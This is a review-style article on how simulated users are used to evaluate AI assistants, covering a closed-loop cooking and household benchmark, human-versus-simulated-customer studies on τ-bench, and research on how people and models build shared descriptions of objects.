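In one household run, the user has to collect three plates and two glasses and put them in the dishwasher. The user is in a bedroom when the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts writing directions to the kitchen. The directions are to turn right three times and go through the door, but the message takes twelve ticks to arrive, and by then the user has walked into the kitchen without help.

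The user replies "Got it, turning around", makes the three turns and tries to go through a door that isn't there. It then says it is already in the kitchen and turns back. The detour takes about six ticks, or seven seconds.

Only closed-loop evaluation shows that the message wasted the user's time. In an offline replay, the recorded person would walk on to the living room whatever the assistant said. A grader could compare the message with the view from the bedroom and mark it correct, or with the view from the kitchen and mark it late.

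It shows this accurately only if the simulated user reacts as a person would. Someone who has just walked into a kitchen would probably ignore directions to it. The simulated user obeyed them, even though it had access to information about where it was and was supposed to have little trust in AI. The delay was the assistant's fault, but the simulated user may have made its effects worse.

Closed-loop tests also give researchers less control. A recording shows every assistant the same events, but in a closed-loop test a planned mistake happens only if the simulated user gets far enough in the task. When Zheng and colleagues calculate how many mistakes an assistant caught, they leave out those that never happened, so two assistants may be scored on different sets of mistakes.

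### How the simulated user works

The user model gets much of its knowledge of the scene as text from the simulator's records, such as what the simulated user is holding and which of its actions are still queued. On the phone tasks, the user model reads a description of the screen while the assistant looks at screenshots. This text is much more reliable than EgoBench's fixed description because the simulator updates it after every action.

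The user can still say things that aren't true, because the same model produces its words and actions but nothing forces them to match. Later in the dishwasher run, it says it has picked up a plate and a glass two ticks before it has the glass. In a cooking run, it insists, against the assistant's advice, that it will add lettuce to the fish and chips, but it never does.

Actions are as detailed as the instructions people give, such as "put the pan on the stove". The user can also refer to "the pan on your left", and a separate language model works out which pan that is. The simulator then breaks the command into small movements.

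Four traits shape how the user behaves, each with three levels.

| Trait | One end of the scale | Other end | Does the assistant know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Struggles to turn a goal into steps | Plans ahead | No |
| Trust in AI | Checks disputed advice against memory and what it can see | Takes plausible advice seriously | No |
| Speed | Careful and methodical | Quick, overlaps tasks | Yes |
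| Interruption | Welcomes step-by-step help | Wants only necessary comments | Yes |

The traits allow 81 combinations, but the benchmark pairs each of its 105 cases with only three of them, which gives 315 scenarios. Some published comparisons change several traits at once. In one, a simulated novice with high trust took 397 ticks to make a burrito and kept asking for the next step, while an expert with low trust took 331 and corrected the assistant when its advice came late. The example shows that the instructions affect behaviour, but not which trait caused the difference.

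### Mistakes on a schedule

A capable user model might rarely make mistakes by itself, so Zheng and colleagues plan them in advance. The 105 cases contain 251 planned errors, along with 88 questions, 29 requests such as "tell me when the rice is ready", and three changes of plan. A control program, which they call a harness, carries out each error:

1. The user reaches a chosen point in the task, and the harness takes over its action queue.
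2. The harness tells the user model privately what mistake it is making. The model controls only what the user says, and must not hint at the mistake.
3. If the assistant points out the mistake, the user's level of trust determines how easily it is convinced.
4. Once the user accepts the correction, it regains control of its actions and can put things right.

If the assistant never notices the mistake, the harness gives back control when the mistake is complete or has lasted too long. In one run, the user puts raw fish on a plate. The assistant warns the user 11 ticks later, and the user replies "Good catch" and clears the plate.

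This method lets designers plan the same mistakes for every assistant, which EgoBench's hard mode doesn't allow. But the cooking instructions also forbid the simulated user from fixing a mistake before the assistant has found it: "If the plate is wrong, serve it wrong." A real cook would sometimes notice the raw fish without help, so the rule makes the assistant's warnings matter more than they would in a real kitchen. It probably also lowers the success rate.

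The harness may also penalize false alarms too little. The user model has exact information about the mistake it is making, so it can pick out the one correct warning among several wrong ones. A person would have to check them all, or would stop listening. Kimi-VL-Thinking, a small open model, detected 74.0% of the household errors, compared with 62.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But only 26.7% of its household messages passed a factual check, compared with 77.7% of GPT-6 Astra's.

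### How well the assistants do

The two best assistants are practically tied. Averaged over the three settings, Gemini 4 Argon completes 53.4% of tasks in time and Claude Opus 5.5 53.5%, though the abstract lists only Gemini 4 Argon as the best. If every scenario counted equally, Gemini 4 Argon would lead by about 56.6% to 56.1%.

For these figures, every message in the cooking and household settings arrived after a fixed delay of two ticks. Zheng and colleagues also ran both settings with each model's actual response time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in time, and the number after the arrow is the result with the actual response time.

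| Assistant | Cooking | Household | Phone | Average response time, cooking | Message quality, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 → 33.1 | 15.6 → 12.9 | 83.7 | 6.5 s | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 → 31.8 | 14.2 → 5.3 | 89.3 | 6.4 s | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4 → 29.8 | 14.7 → 10.7 | 78.5 | 5.1 s | 73.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9 → 30.0 | 15.6 → 8.0 | 87.4 | 5.2 s | 75.8 |
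| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 → 28.4 | 10.7 → 8.0 | 90.4 | 6.6 s | 76.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 → 42.7 | 12.4 → 9.3 | 44.1 | 1.5 s | 21.6 |

With real delays in those two settings, Gemini 4 Argon's average over all three would be about 43%. Its warnings came too late more often with its real delay, so it prevented 39.9% of cooking errors, compared with 62.3% with the fixed delay. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, did about as well at cooking with either delay because its typical response takes two ticks anyway. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers accessed the models, since Muse Glimmer ran on a dedicated chip while the leading models answered over the internet.

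The last column shows the quality of the assistant's messages with the fixed delay. Two model judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, check whether each message is factually correct, relevant, possible to act on, responsive to what the user wants, and concise. If a judge finds a false claim, it gives the message a zero, however helpful the rest is. The judges have the simulator's records, so they can catch an invented detail that EgoBench's checker would miss.

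Even the best assistants often make factual errors and give impractical advice. In cooking, 70.2% of Gemini 4 Argon's messages passed the factual check and 71.4% passed the check for usable guidance. When the simulated user asked how many times it had done something, such as visiting a station, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of any model, at only 52.8%. According to the project page for *Interactive Visual Gym*, assistants also often give too much advice at bad moments, and their messages get worse as a run goes on, especially those of open models.

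Something other than the quality of the advice is probably holding down the household scores, perhaps the user model's difficulty in finding its way around. The five leading commercial models all complete between 10% and 16% of the household tasks, and Muse Glimmer does about as well despite sending much poorer messages. A run with no assistant would show how much the advice contributes, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one with simulated users.

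They do report how success changes when a different model plays the user. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant in the same 90 cooking runs, 28.9% succeeded in time with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user, 23.3% with GPT-6 Astra, 21.1% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2% with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The differences among the first three could be due to chance, since each rate represents about 20 to 25 successes. Qwen3.8-27B's rate is clearly lower, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble following the user's complicated instructions. A simulated user that acts can itself fail the task, so its ability affects the score more directly than that of a user that only talks.

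### Training an assistant with the simulated user

A closed-loop simulator can also produce training data, because each message has consequences that a program can score. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and a simulated novice cook. Their method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same scenario several times and then makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The score for one attempt was

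r = S + 0.30P − 0.02 min(F, 15) − 0.05 min(T/200, 1)

S is 1 if the user completed the dish, and P is 1 if the assistant prevented the planned error; each is 0 otherwise. F is the number of false alarms, and T is the number of turns. A run with a completed dish, a prevented error, five false alarms and 100 turns would score 1 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.025, or 1.175. Without the completed dish, the same run would score 0.175.

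After 12 rounds of training, task success on 30 scenarios not used in training rose from 64.4% to 67.8%, and message quality rose from 24.3% to 30.2%. The gain in task success is very weak evidence of improvement because each scenario ran three times, so the trained model completed only three more runs out of 90 (61 instead of 58). The gain in message quality is more convincing because it is large compared with the variation between repeats. But the training scenarios used the same kitchens and recipes, so neither result shows that the assistant would do better with an unfamiliar dish.

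After training, the assistant also caught fewer mistakes (28.7%, down from 43.0%) and raised fewer false alarms (391, down from 517). This is probably because the scoring rule deducts points for false alarms but not directly for staying silent. Similar training on the phone tasks produced no reliable improvement.

An accident in this experiment shows how much such scores can depend on the model playing the user. In an earlier evaluation, Gemini 3.7 Flash played the cook, and the untrained assistant succeeded 33.3% of the time, rising to 42.2% after training. In the later one, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, and the untrained assistant succeeded 64.4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because other details also differed. Still, the 31-point gap is several times larger than either gain from training, and a benchmark that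 relies on a hosted user model could change in this way without its designers noticing.

### What happened when people played the cook

Zheng and colleagues had 45 people play the cooking game in a web browser, moving the cook with the keyboard and typing messages to the assistant. After a tutorial, participants played four games alone and then nine with help, split into three rounds. Each round included three assistants, labelled A, B and C, and participants then ranked them by how good the experience had been. The study used seven models in total, most of them older than those in the main results.

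The researchers then compared the message-quality score with these rankings. For each person and each pair of assistants, they checked whether the assistant the person preferred also had the higher average score in that person's games. It did in 78.5% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With three pairs per person, there were at most 135 comparisons, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

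This is good evidence that the judges' scores reflect what people like in an assistant, at least in this game. But the scores in this comparison came from games with real people, so they don't show whether the simulated user is realistic.

Agreement on preferences also doesn't mean agreement on task success. In the main cooking results, Muse Glimmer and GPT-6 Astra complete about the same share of dishes, but their quality scores are 21.6 and 76.0. People would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, but a designer couldn't infer from that preference which assistant helps more people finish a dish.

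The sharpest difference between people and the simulated user is how much they talk.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 5.87 | 7.38 |
| Messages per 100 ticks | 0.39 | 16.10 |
| Assistant messages answered within ten ticks | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Messages that announce the user's next action | 1.3% | 23.8% |

The simulated user's message rate excludes the time when the harness controls the user's actions. Including that time lowers the rate to 11.70, still 30 times the human rate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the user model usually speaks because the program so often prompts it to consider speaking. The human participants also had to type messages on the same keyboard that controlled the cook, so people who could answer aloud in a real kitchen might talk more than they did.

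People who didn't answer the assistant may still have followed its advice. When it mentioned an ingredient, participants with high trust picked that ingredient up soon afterwards 32.3% of the time, compared with 32.9% for simulated users with high trust. For low trust, the figures were 24.3% and 20.1%. Some would have picked it up anyway, but the similar rates suggest that simulated users follow advice about as often as people do, even though they discuss it far more.

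Evidence on the other traits is mixed. Both people and simulated users who preferred few interruptions asked for guidance less often. Low-trust users of both kinds also disagreed with the assistant more, but the researchers had sorted people into trust groups partly by having a language model read their conversations. People who argued were therefore likely to be placed in the low-trust group, which makes this match less informative.

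A high similarity score can also hide a large difference. The researchers compared how much a behaviour changes between groups, not how common it is. For two changes x and y, the score is

similarity = 1 − |x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Action efficiency compares the time taken to make a dish with the time of an error-free run, and is zero if the dish is unfinished. It was 73.7% for cautious people and 76.0% for faster ones, compared with 9.9% and 11.5% for the corresponding simulated users. The similarity score is 0.82 because it compares the differences between cautious and faster users, which are 2.3 and 1.6 points, even though the people were about seven times as efficient. Planned errors and weak assistants probably explain part of this gap in efficiency.

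People's mistakes partly matched the planned ones. In 55 games without an assistant, Zheng and colleagues found 112 errors of types the harness can produce, most often incorrect preparation and food left cooking unattended. They found another 51 errors of other types, 30 of which were problems with the game's controls. The planned errors are therefore plausible, but the researchers didn't try to match how often people make each type.

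In their last practice game, with no assistant, participants completed the dish 79.3% of the time. With the best assistant, Gemini 4 Argon, the simulated user completed 60.9% of dishes in time. The participants could take longer and had no planned errors to deal with, so the gap doesn't show that an assistant makes people worse at cooking. But it does make 60.9% a poor estimate of how often a person would succeed with Gemini 4 Argon. A better test of the simulator would be to run simulated users on the same recipes with the study's seven assistants, then compare which assistants led to the most finished dishes for simulated users and for people.

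## Do simulated users behave like people in text conversations?

The largest direct comparisons of simulated users with people use text-only customer service tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about tasks with images. The customer never has to describe an object, such as a bottle on a shelf, for the agent to find. But these comparisons do measure how much customers say at once, when they ask questions and how they react to mistakes, which are choices customers also make in tasks with images.

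Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant read a customer's instruction, typed messages to the agent as that customer, and then filled in a survey. Three people attempted each of the 165 retail and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come from the customers or from chance.

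The people in this comparison were probably more careful than average. GPT-5 checked whether each participant had kept to the role and answered the survey properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. To test this filter, one of the researchers independently judged 51 conversations. The researcher agreed with 34 of GPT-5's 36 acceptances, but would have kept six of the 15 conversations it rejected. The filter therefore probably removed some participants who were clumsy but genuine, along with the careless ones.

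### Terse people and polite models

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when the agent asked for them, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns with a thank-you.

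In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human participant answered "No" and twice repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked the agent for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to go ahead with adding some extra bags to another reservation.

To find out how typical such differences are, Zhou and colleagues counted how often each habit occurs and compared the rates with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a measure of similarity from 0 to 100:

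Dice = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

M is the model's rate and H is the rate for people. Very short messages (three words or fewer) made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score is 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 × 100, or 6.7. Identical rates would score 100. The same calculation gives the other scores in this table.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
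| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Contains a polite word, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Changes approach or asks for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

People can be brief because they are answering a question the agent has just asked, so a reply like "80273" is enough. EgoBench's shopper, which has to keep repeating full descriptions, probably differs from people at least as much as GPT-4o does here.

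### Six scores in one index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of those scores are averages of Dice scores for related habits. The communication style score, for example, covers habits such as message length and politeness.

The outcome score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulated user matches its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, find the gap between the two success rates in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error. An average gap of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90.

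For the ratings score, the user model fills in the survey about the same conversations that people rated. The score falls as the model's answers differ more from people's.

| Part of the index | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 97.9 |
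| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 models. People score 92.7 rather than 100 because the three groups of participants also differed from one another.

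About two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. τ-bench doesn't use the customer's ratings, and an agent may do equally well with a polite customer and a curt one. So a gap of 16.7 points on the index doesn't mean that the agent's success rate is wrong by a similar amount. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human score for outcomes, at 91.9, although its index of 60.3 put it 28th of the 31 models. A designer who only wants a realistic success rate might reasonably choose it over most of the models that talk more like people.

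The Dice formula also gives rare habits a lot of influence. If people make accusations in only 1% of their messages and a model never does, the model still scores 0 for accusations. A model that writes 50 words where people write 60 scores 91 for length.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that most measures of realism are coarse and assess only individual dialogues. The User-Sim Index compares rates across hundreds of conversations, but it is still coarse because it is a single number. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

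More capable models don't reliably play customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. General ability and realism tended to rise together only among OpenAI's models. None of the 31 models dates from the second half of 2026, so the scores don't show how well the latest models play customers.

### The effect on the agent's success rate

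The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users, a gap too large to be due to chance. It also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get frustrated.

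The inflation is smaller for some models. The overall success rate with a simulated customer can't differ from the rate with people by more than the model's calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The overall rate is within about 10 points of the human rate when GPT-4o is the customer and within about eight when Claude 3.7 Sonnet is. Comparing the three groups of people with one another also gave an average calibration error of eight points, so some of each model's gap is probably noise.

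It's also unclear which habits make a customer easy to serve. Giving an order number early probably helps the agent more than saying "please", but the main comparison changes all the habits at once, so it can't separate their effects. A more direct test would run the same user model twice, once letting it volunteer details and once making it wait for questions.

All four models trained to imitate people or play characters gave success rates below 63.6%. One was UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on the human side of ChatGPT conversations. It included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

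Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to these models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. This is plausible for UserLM-8b, which learned from general summaries of what people wanted, whereas a simulated τ-bench customer has to keep track of exact items, payment methods and fallbacks.

The result also weakens Naous and colleagues' argument that an assistant's lower score with UserLM-8b is more realistic. They may be right about coding and mathematics problems, which are closer to UserLM-8b's training data. But a simulated user can lower the score either by talking like a person or by playing its part badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

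### When the customer and the database disagree

The people in the study often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Taken at face value, these figures mean that customers were about equally likely to report success whether the run had passed or failed the check.

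Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request, so it can do the right thing without giving the customer what they wanted. The survey had a separate answer for tasks the agent couldn't complete because of a policy it had clearly explained, and 81% of the runs with that answer passed the check. If the 33% includes these refusals, it overstates how often the check missed a real failure.

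The 70.6% is harder to explain. If the check passed 63.6% of the 495 runs, it failed about 180, and customers were satisfied with about 127 of those (70.6%). The check could be too strict. For instance, Mei Davis's agent has to state two exact amounts, but a customer who gets her refund may not care that one is missing. Some tasks may also have more than one reasonable solution, although the answer key accepts only one.

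But customers can't see every error either. An agent can tell a customer that the refund is on its way and then send it to the wrong card. The participants could see some of the agent's tool calls in the chat window, but few people would compare the codes in them with an order. They also didn't have the shop's policy, and a customer has reason to be pleased when an agent wrongly waives a fee. Real customers would discover the wrong refund later from their bank statements, but the participants filled in the survey straight after the chat, and no real refunds were made.

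A participant can also forget part of the task. If the instruction mentions two exchanges and the participant asks for only one, the agent can do everything the participant asked and still fail the check. The participant's answer and the check would both be right, because the answer is based on the request and the check on the full instruction.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check is largely unrelated to the quality that people perceive. Their data support this but don't show that the check is usually wrong about whether the agent did its job. To find out, someone who knows the shop's policy could compare the database changes in the roughly 127 disputed failures with what each customer asked for. Until then, the check is better evidence than the survey of the order's state, though the survey better reflects the customer's experience.

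A language model's ratings are a poor substitute for people's survey answers. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, a difference of more than half the scale's range. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

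### How results differ between tasks and people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer tasks with a wider range of people. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and most of the nine groups had about 40 people. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and the simulated user in the main comparison. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions, so that neither people nor models would act out a character.

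Before comparing people with models, the researchers tested how much the choice of user model affects the agent's success rate. On all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest difference is about nine points, more than twice the largest change in any agent's average when EgoBench's designers replaced the user model. Each rate comes from three runs, and results varied between runs, so the true difference could be several points smaller or larger. Newer models may also have seen τ-bench's tasks during training, which could make them better at playing its customers.

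For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks of different difficulty. GPT-4o played both agent and customer five times on every retail task, and the researchers picked three tasks from each of six levels, from no successes to five. In the United States, the agent did better with people than with the simulated user on the hardest tasks and worse on moderately difficult ones:

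| Tasks | Success with the simulated user | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level of six | 60% | 39.0% |
| All six levels, weighted equally | 50.0% | 45.2% |

Part of the result for the hardest tasks would appear even if people and the simulated user behaved identically. The researchers selected these tasks because the agent had failed five times, which can happen by bad luck. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after five failures would be one in seven, or 14%, rather than zero.

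The 30.8% with people is still about twice that estimate, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Luck explains almost none of the gap at the fourth level, where the same calculation gives 57%. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result a lot. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty groups are more reliable in this respect because they are based on the agent's average success over all 31 user models.

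The simulated user matched some groups of people better than others. Among participants in the United States, the calibration error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded more often with the first group, at 50.6% compared with 39.4%. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues found a clear difference, with the odds of success about 1.8 times as high for the Standard American English group.

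The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the African American Vernacular English group of that age had only 22 participants. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of attempts by Indian participants, 43.7% by Nigerians and 43.5% by Kenyans. These differences between countries could be due to chance.

In the United States, the two groups differed in both race and dialect, so the study doesn't establish that dialect itself caused the gap. Their messages were about equally long and equally polite. The clearest difference was in the agent's tool calls. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong in 39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The agent may have misunderstood them, or they may have given it different details. Reading the conversations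 with wrong details would help show which explanation is right.

### Too easy on average

On average, both studies found that agents do better with simulated users than with real people. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as too easy. In Seshadri and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 45.2% to 50.0%, although it led to an underestimate of the agent's performance on the hardest tasks. The average increase of about five points is consistent with the limit of about 10 points for GPT-4o in Zhou and colleagues' study. The highest figure in that study, 77.8%, is for a different user model.

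The inflation of success rates in *Lost in Simulation* would probably be larger over the full retail benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues gave each level of difficulty equal weight, but the full benchmark has more easy tasks than hard ones, since GPT-4o succeeds on 67.8% of it with itself as the customer. On the easiest tasks, success rates were consistently higher with the simulated user than with the younger participants in all four countries.

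A simulated user can also match one group of customers on average but be much easier for the agent to help than another group. The 50.0% success rate with the simulated user is almost exactly the rate with speakers of Standard American English, but more than 10 points higher than the rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Both studies found that simulated users are more polite than people, but their findings on message length differ. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated users averaged 13.4 words per message, and the two groups of people in the United States averaged 12.6 and 12.4. A simulated user that matches the average may still vary its message length unlike any person, because people can reach a similar average by writing many three-word answers and some long messages.

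### Who caused the failures

The human customers in *Lost in Simulation* caused many of the failures themselves. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | With people | With the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 11 | 22 |
| Customer | 28 | 18 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |
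| Something else | 1 | 4 |

If these proportions applied to all the failures, the agent alone would have been at fault in roughly 13% of conversations with people and 24% of those with the simulated user. So the lower success rate with people may reflect how they delivered the task rather than worse work by the agent. A shop that wants to know how many customers will get the right item should still count the failures people cause, and a good agent can prevent some of them by checking what the customer wants. The simulated user may be more useful to a developer looking for the agent's own mistakes, because it causes fewer failures itself.

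These mistakes could also explain why some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were satisfied, since a participant who has left something out is likely to believe that the agent completed the task. But the agents and tasks were different, and their filter should have removed some participants who strayed from their instructions.

### The limits of role-play

Participants in both studies only pretended to want things, and this may have caused many of their mistakes. One task in *Lost in Simulation* gives the customer an order of more than $1,160 and a card with $1,131 left. The customer should ask to split the payment between two cards. If the shop doesn't allow that, they should ask about the most expensive item and whether they can cancel only that one. If they can't, they should ask to switch everything to the cheapest versions. If the total is still too high, they should cancel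 the order.

A real customer with this problem wouldn't have to remember a list of fallbacks and might accept a solution that isn't on it. A participant playing that customer can fail the task by forgetting a step, because the check accepts only one final state. Role-play therefore probably understates how well people do as customers, particularly when the instructions are conditional.

Role-play also removes difficulties that real customers have. The participants had their customer's details on the screen beside the chat, so they never had to search their email for an order number. They were also less likely to be upset about a refund, because it was fictional. The agent's success rate with real customers could therefore be higher or lower than with participants.

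Zhou and colleagues' method of measuring behaviour is also weak. Their program searches for particular words and patterns in all of the customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent. A customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" can therefore raise the count of changes in approach, which is part of the score for reacting to errors. The finding about style has better support. A separate model trained to recognise formal language classed 70% of a simulated user's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

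τ-bench has known faults, including tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and these affect the success rates in both studies. The faults matter less when comparing people with models, because both attempted the same tasks. They could still distort the comparison if ambiguous instructions confuse people more often than they confuse language models.

Two other papers compared simulated users with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics and writing to study 18 assistants. According to Zhou and colleagues, simulated users matched people's evaluations of the assistants better when given a profile of the person to imitate. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared simulated and human users along ten dimensions in four scenarios. Seshadri and colleagues point out that both papers mainly examine how users talk and how realistic they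 seem, so the papers provide less evidence about an agent's success with tools.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compared simulated users' actions, step by step, with those of real customers in online shopping sessions. According to Seshadri and colleagues, it found that the two differed substantially. The customers weren't playing a role, so forgotten instructions can't explain the difference. But the study compared actions on a website, and its results may not apply to how customers talk to an agent.

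## What happens when real people take over in tasks with images?

A customer can tell the agent exactly which order to look up by typing its number, but a shopper who wants a particular bottle has to describe it. People usually work out such descriptions together with the listener. Psychologists study this with a repeated reference game, in which two people have the same set of pictures, often abstract figures called tangrams. One person describes each picture for the other to pick out, and they go through the whole set several times.

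In the usual pattern, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described in 1986, the speaker proposes a description and watches for a sign that the listener has understood. If the sign doesn't come, one of them adds to the description or replaces it. Once both accept it, they use a shorter version in later rounds. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) lists this work among several studies in which partners settled on short descriptions that both understood.

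A shopper at a wine shelf might ask for "the one with the goldish top, next to the tall one". The agent asks whether that means the foil on the neck, the shopper says yes, and from then on they call the bottle "the gold one". Psychologists call this lexical entrainment, according to *TRACE* (2026), a study of how models interpret descriptions of tangrams. Someone who missed the first exchange might not know which bottle "the gold one" is.

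EgoBench's rules allow very little of this. The simulated user repeats the full description each time, so the agent never has to work out what "the gold one" means five messages later. This makes the later messages easier to interpret than a real person's. But the ban on confirming names makes the first identification harder, so the rules could raise or lower the score.

### Do models shorten their descriptions?

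Vision-language models mostly don't shorten their descriptions unless told to. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of models in a repeated game. The people started at 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the fourth round, while their descriptions got shorter and they needed fewer turns. Some referred directly to their shared history, as in "the one we worked hard on last time". The models started at 90% but became less accurate. Their descriptions stayed just as long, and they kept asking for confirmation they no longer needed.

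An earlier study by Zhao and Conwell (2025) found similar results with five leading models of the time. *TRACE* reports that pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of models formed no comparable shared names.

Another 2026 study had found the opposite, with pairs of models reaching near-perfect accuracy and beating pairs of people. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) traces the disagreement to the prompts. Models shortened repeated descriptions when the prompt forcefully told them to use few words, but not when it asked them to be concise yet informative, which is closer to what people do without any instruction.

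A designer can probably get a simulated shopper to say "the gold one" by firmly instructing the model to be brief, but the short description may not pick out the right bottle. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models' descriptions often include unnecessary details and still fail to single out the object. A forceful instruction to be brief could remove the one detail needed to identify it.

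Training may work better than instructions. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* trains a speaker model on estimates of where a human listener would look while searching for the object. Gaze can show that a description fits two objects even when the listener chooses the right one, so it gives the speaker more information than success or failure alone. After training, the speaker's descriptions came much closer to giving only what the listener needs. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) instead trains models in simulated repeated games, where the speaker and listener can both draw on earlier rounds. In both projects, the listener is also a model during training, so people still have to test whether the descriptions work.

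### GuessWhich: replacing the questioner with a person

Researchers put people in the simulated partner's place well before today's models. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guessing game called GuessWhich. The answerer sees a secret picture. The questioner sees only a one-sentence caption and a pool of similar pictures, and asks nine questions before guessing.

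An earlier project had trained two bots for these roles. They first learned to imitate human dialogues and then practised with each other, using reinforcement learning. After the practice, the bots ranked the right picture around 500th out of about 10,000 on average, up from around 1,000th. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether the answerer had also become more useful to people. They collected 560 games with players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, half with the answerer from before the practice and half with the one from after it.

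The table gives the average number of guesses needed to find the picture, so lower is better.

| Questioner | Answerer before practice | Answerer after practice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot before practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

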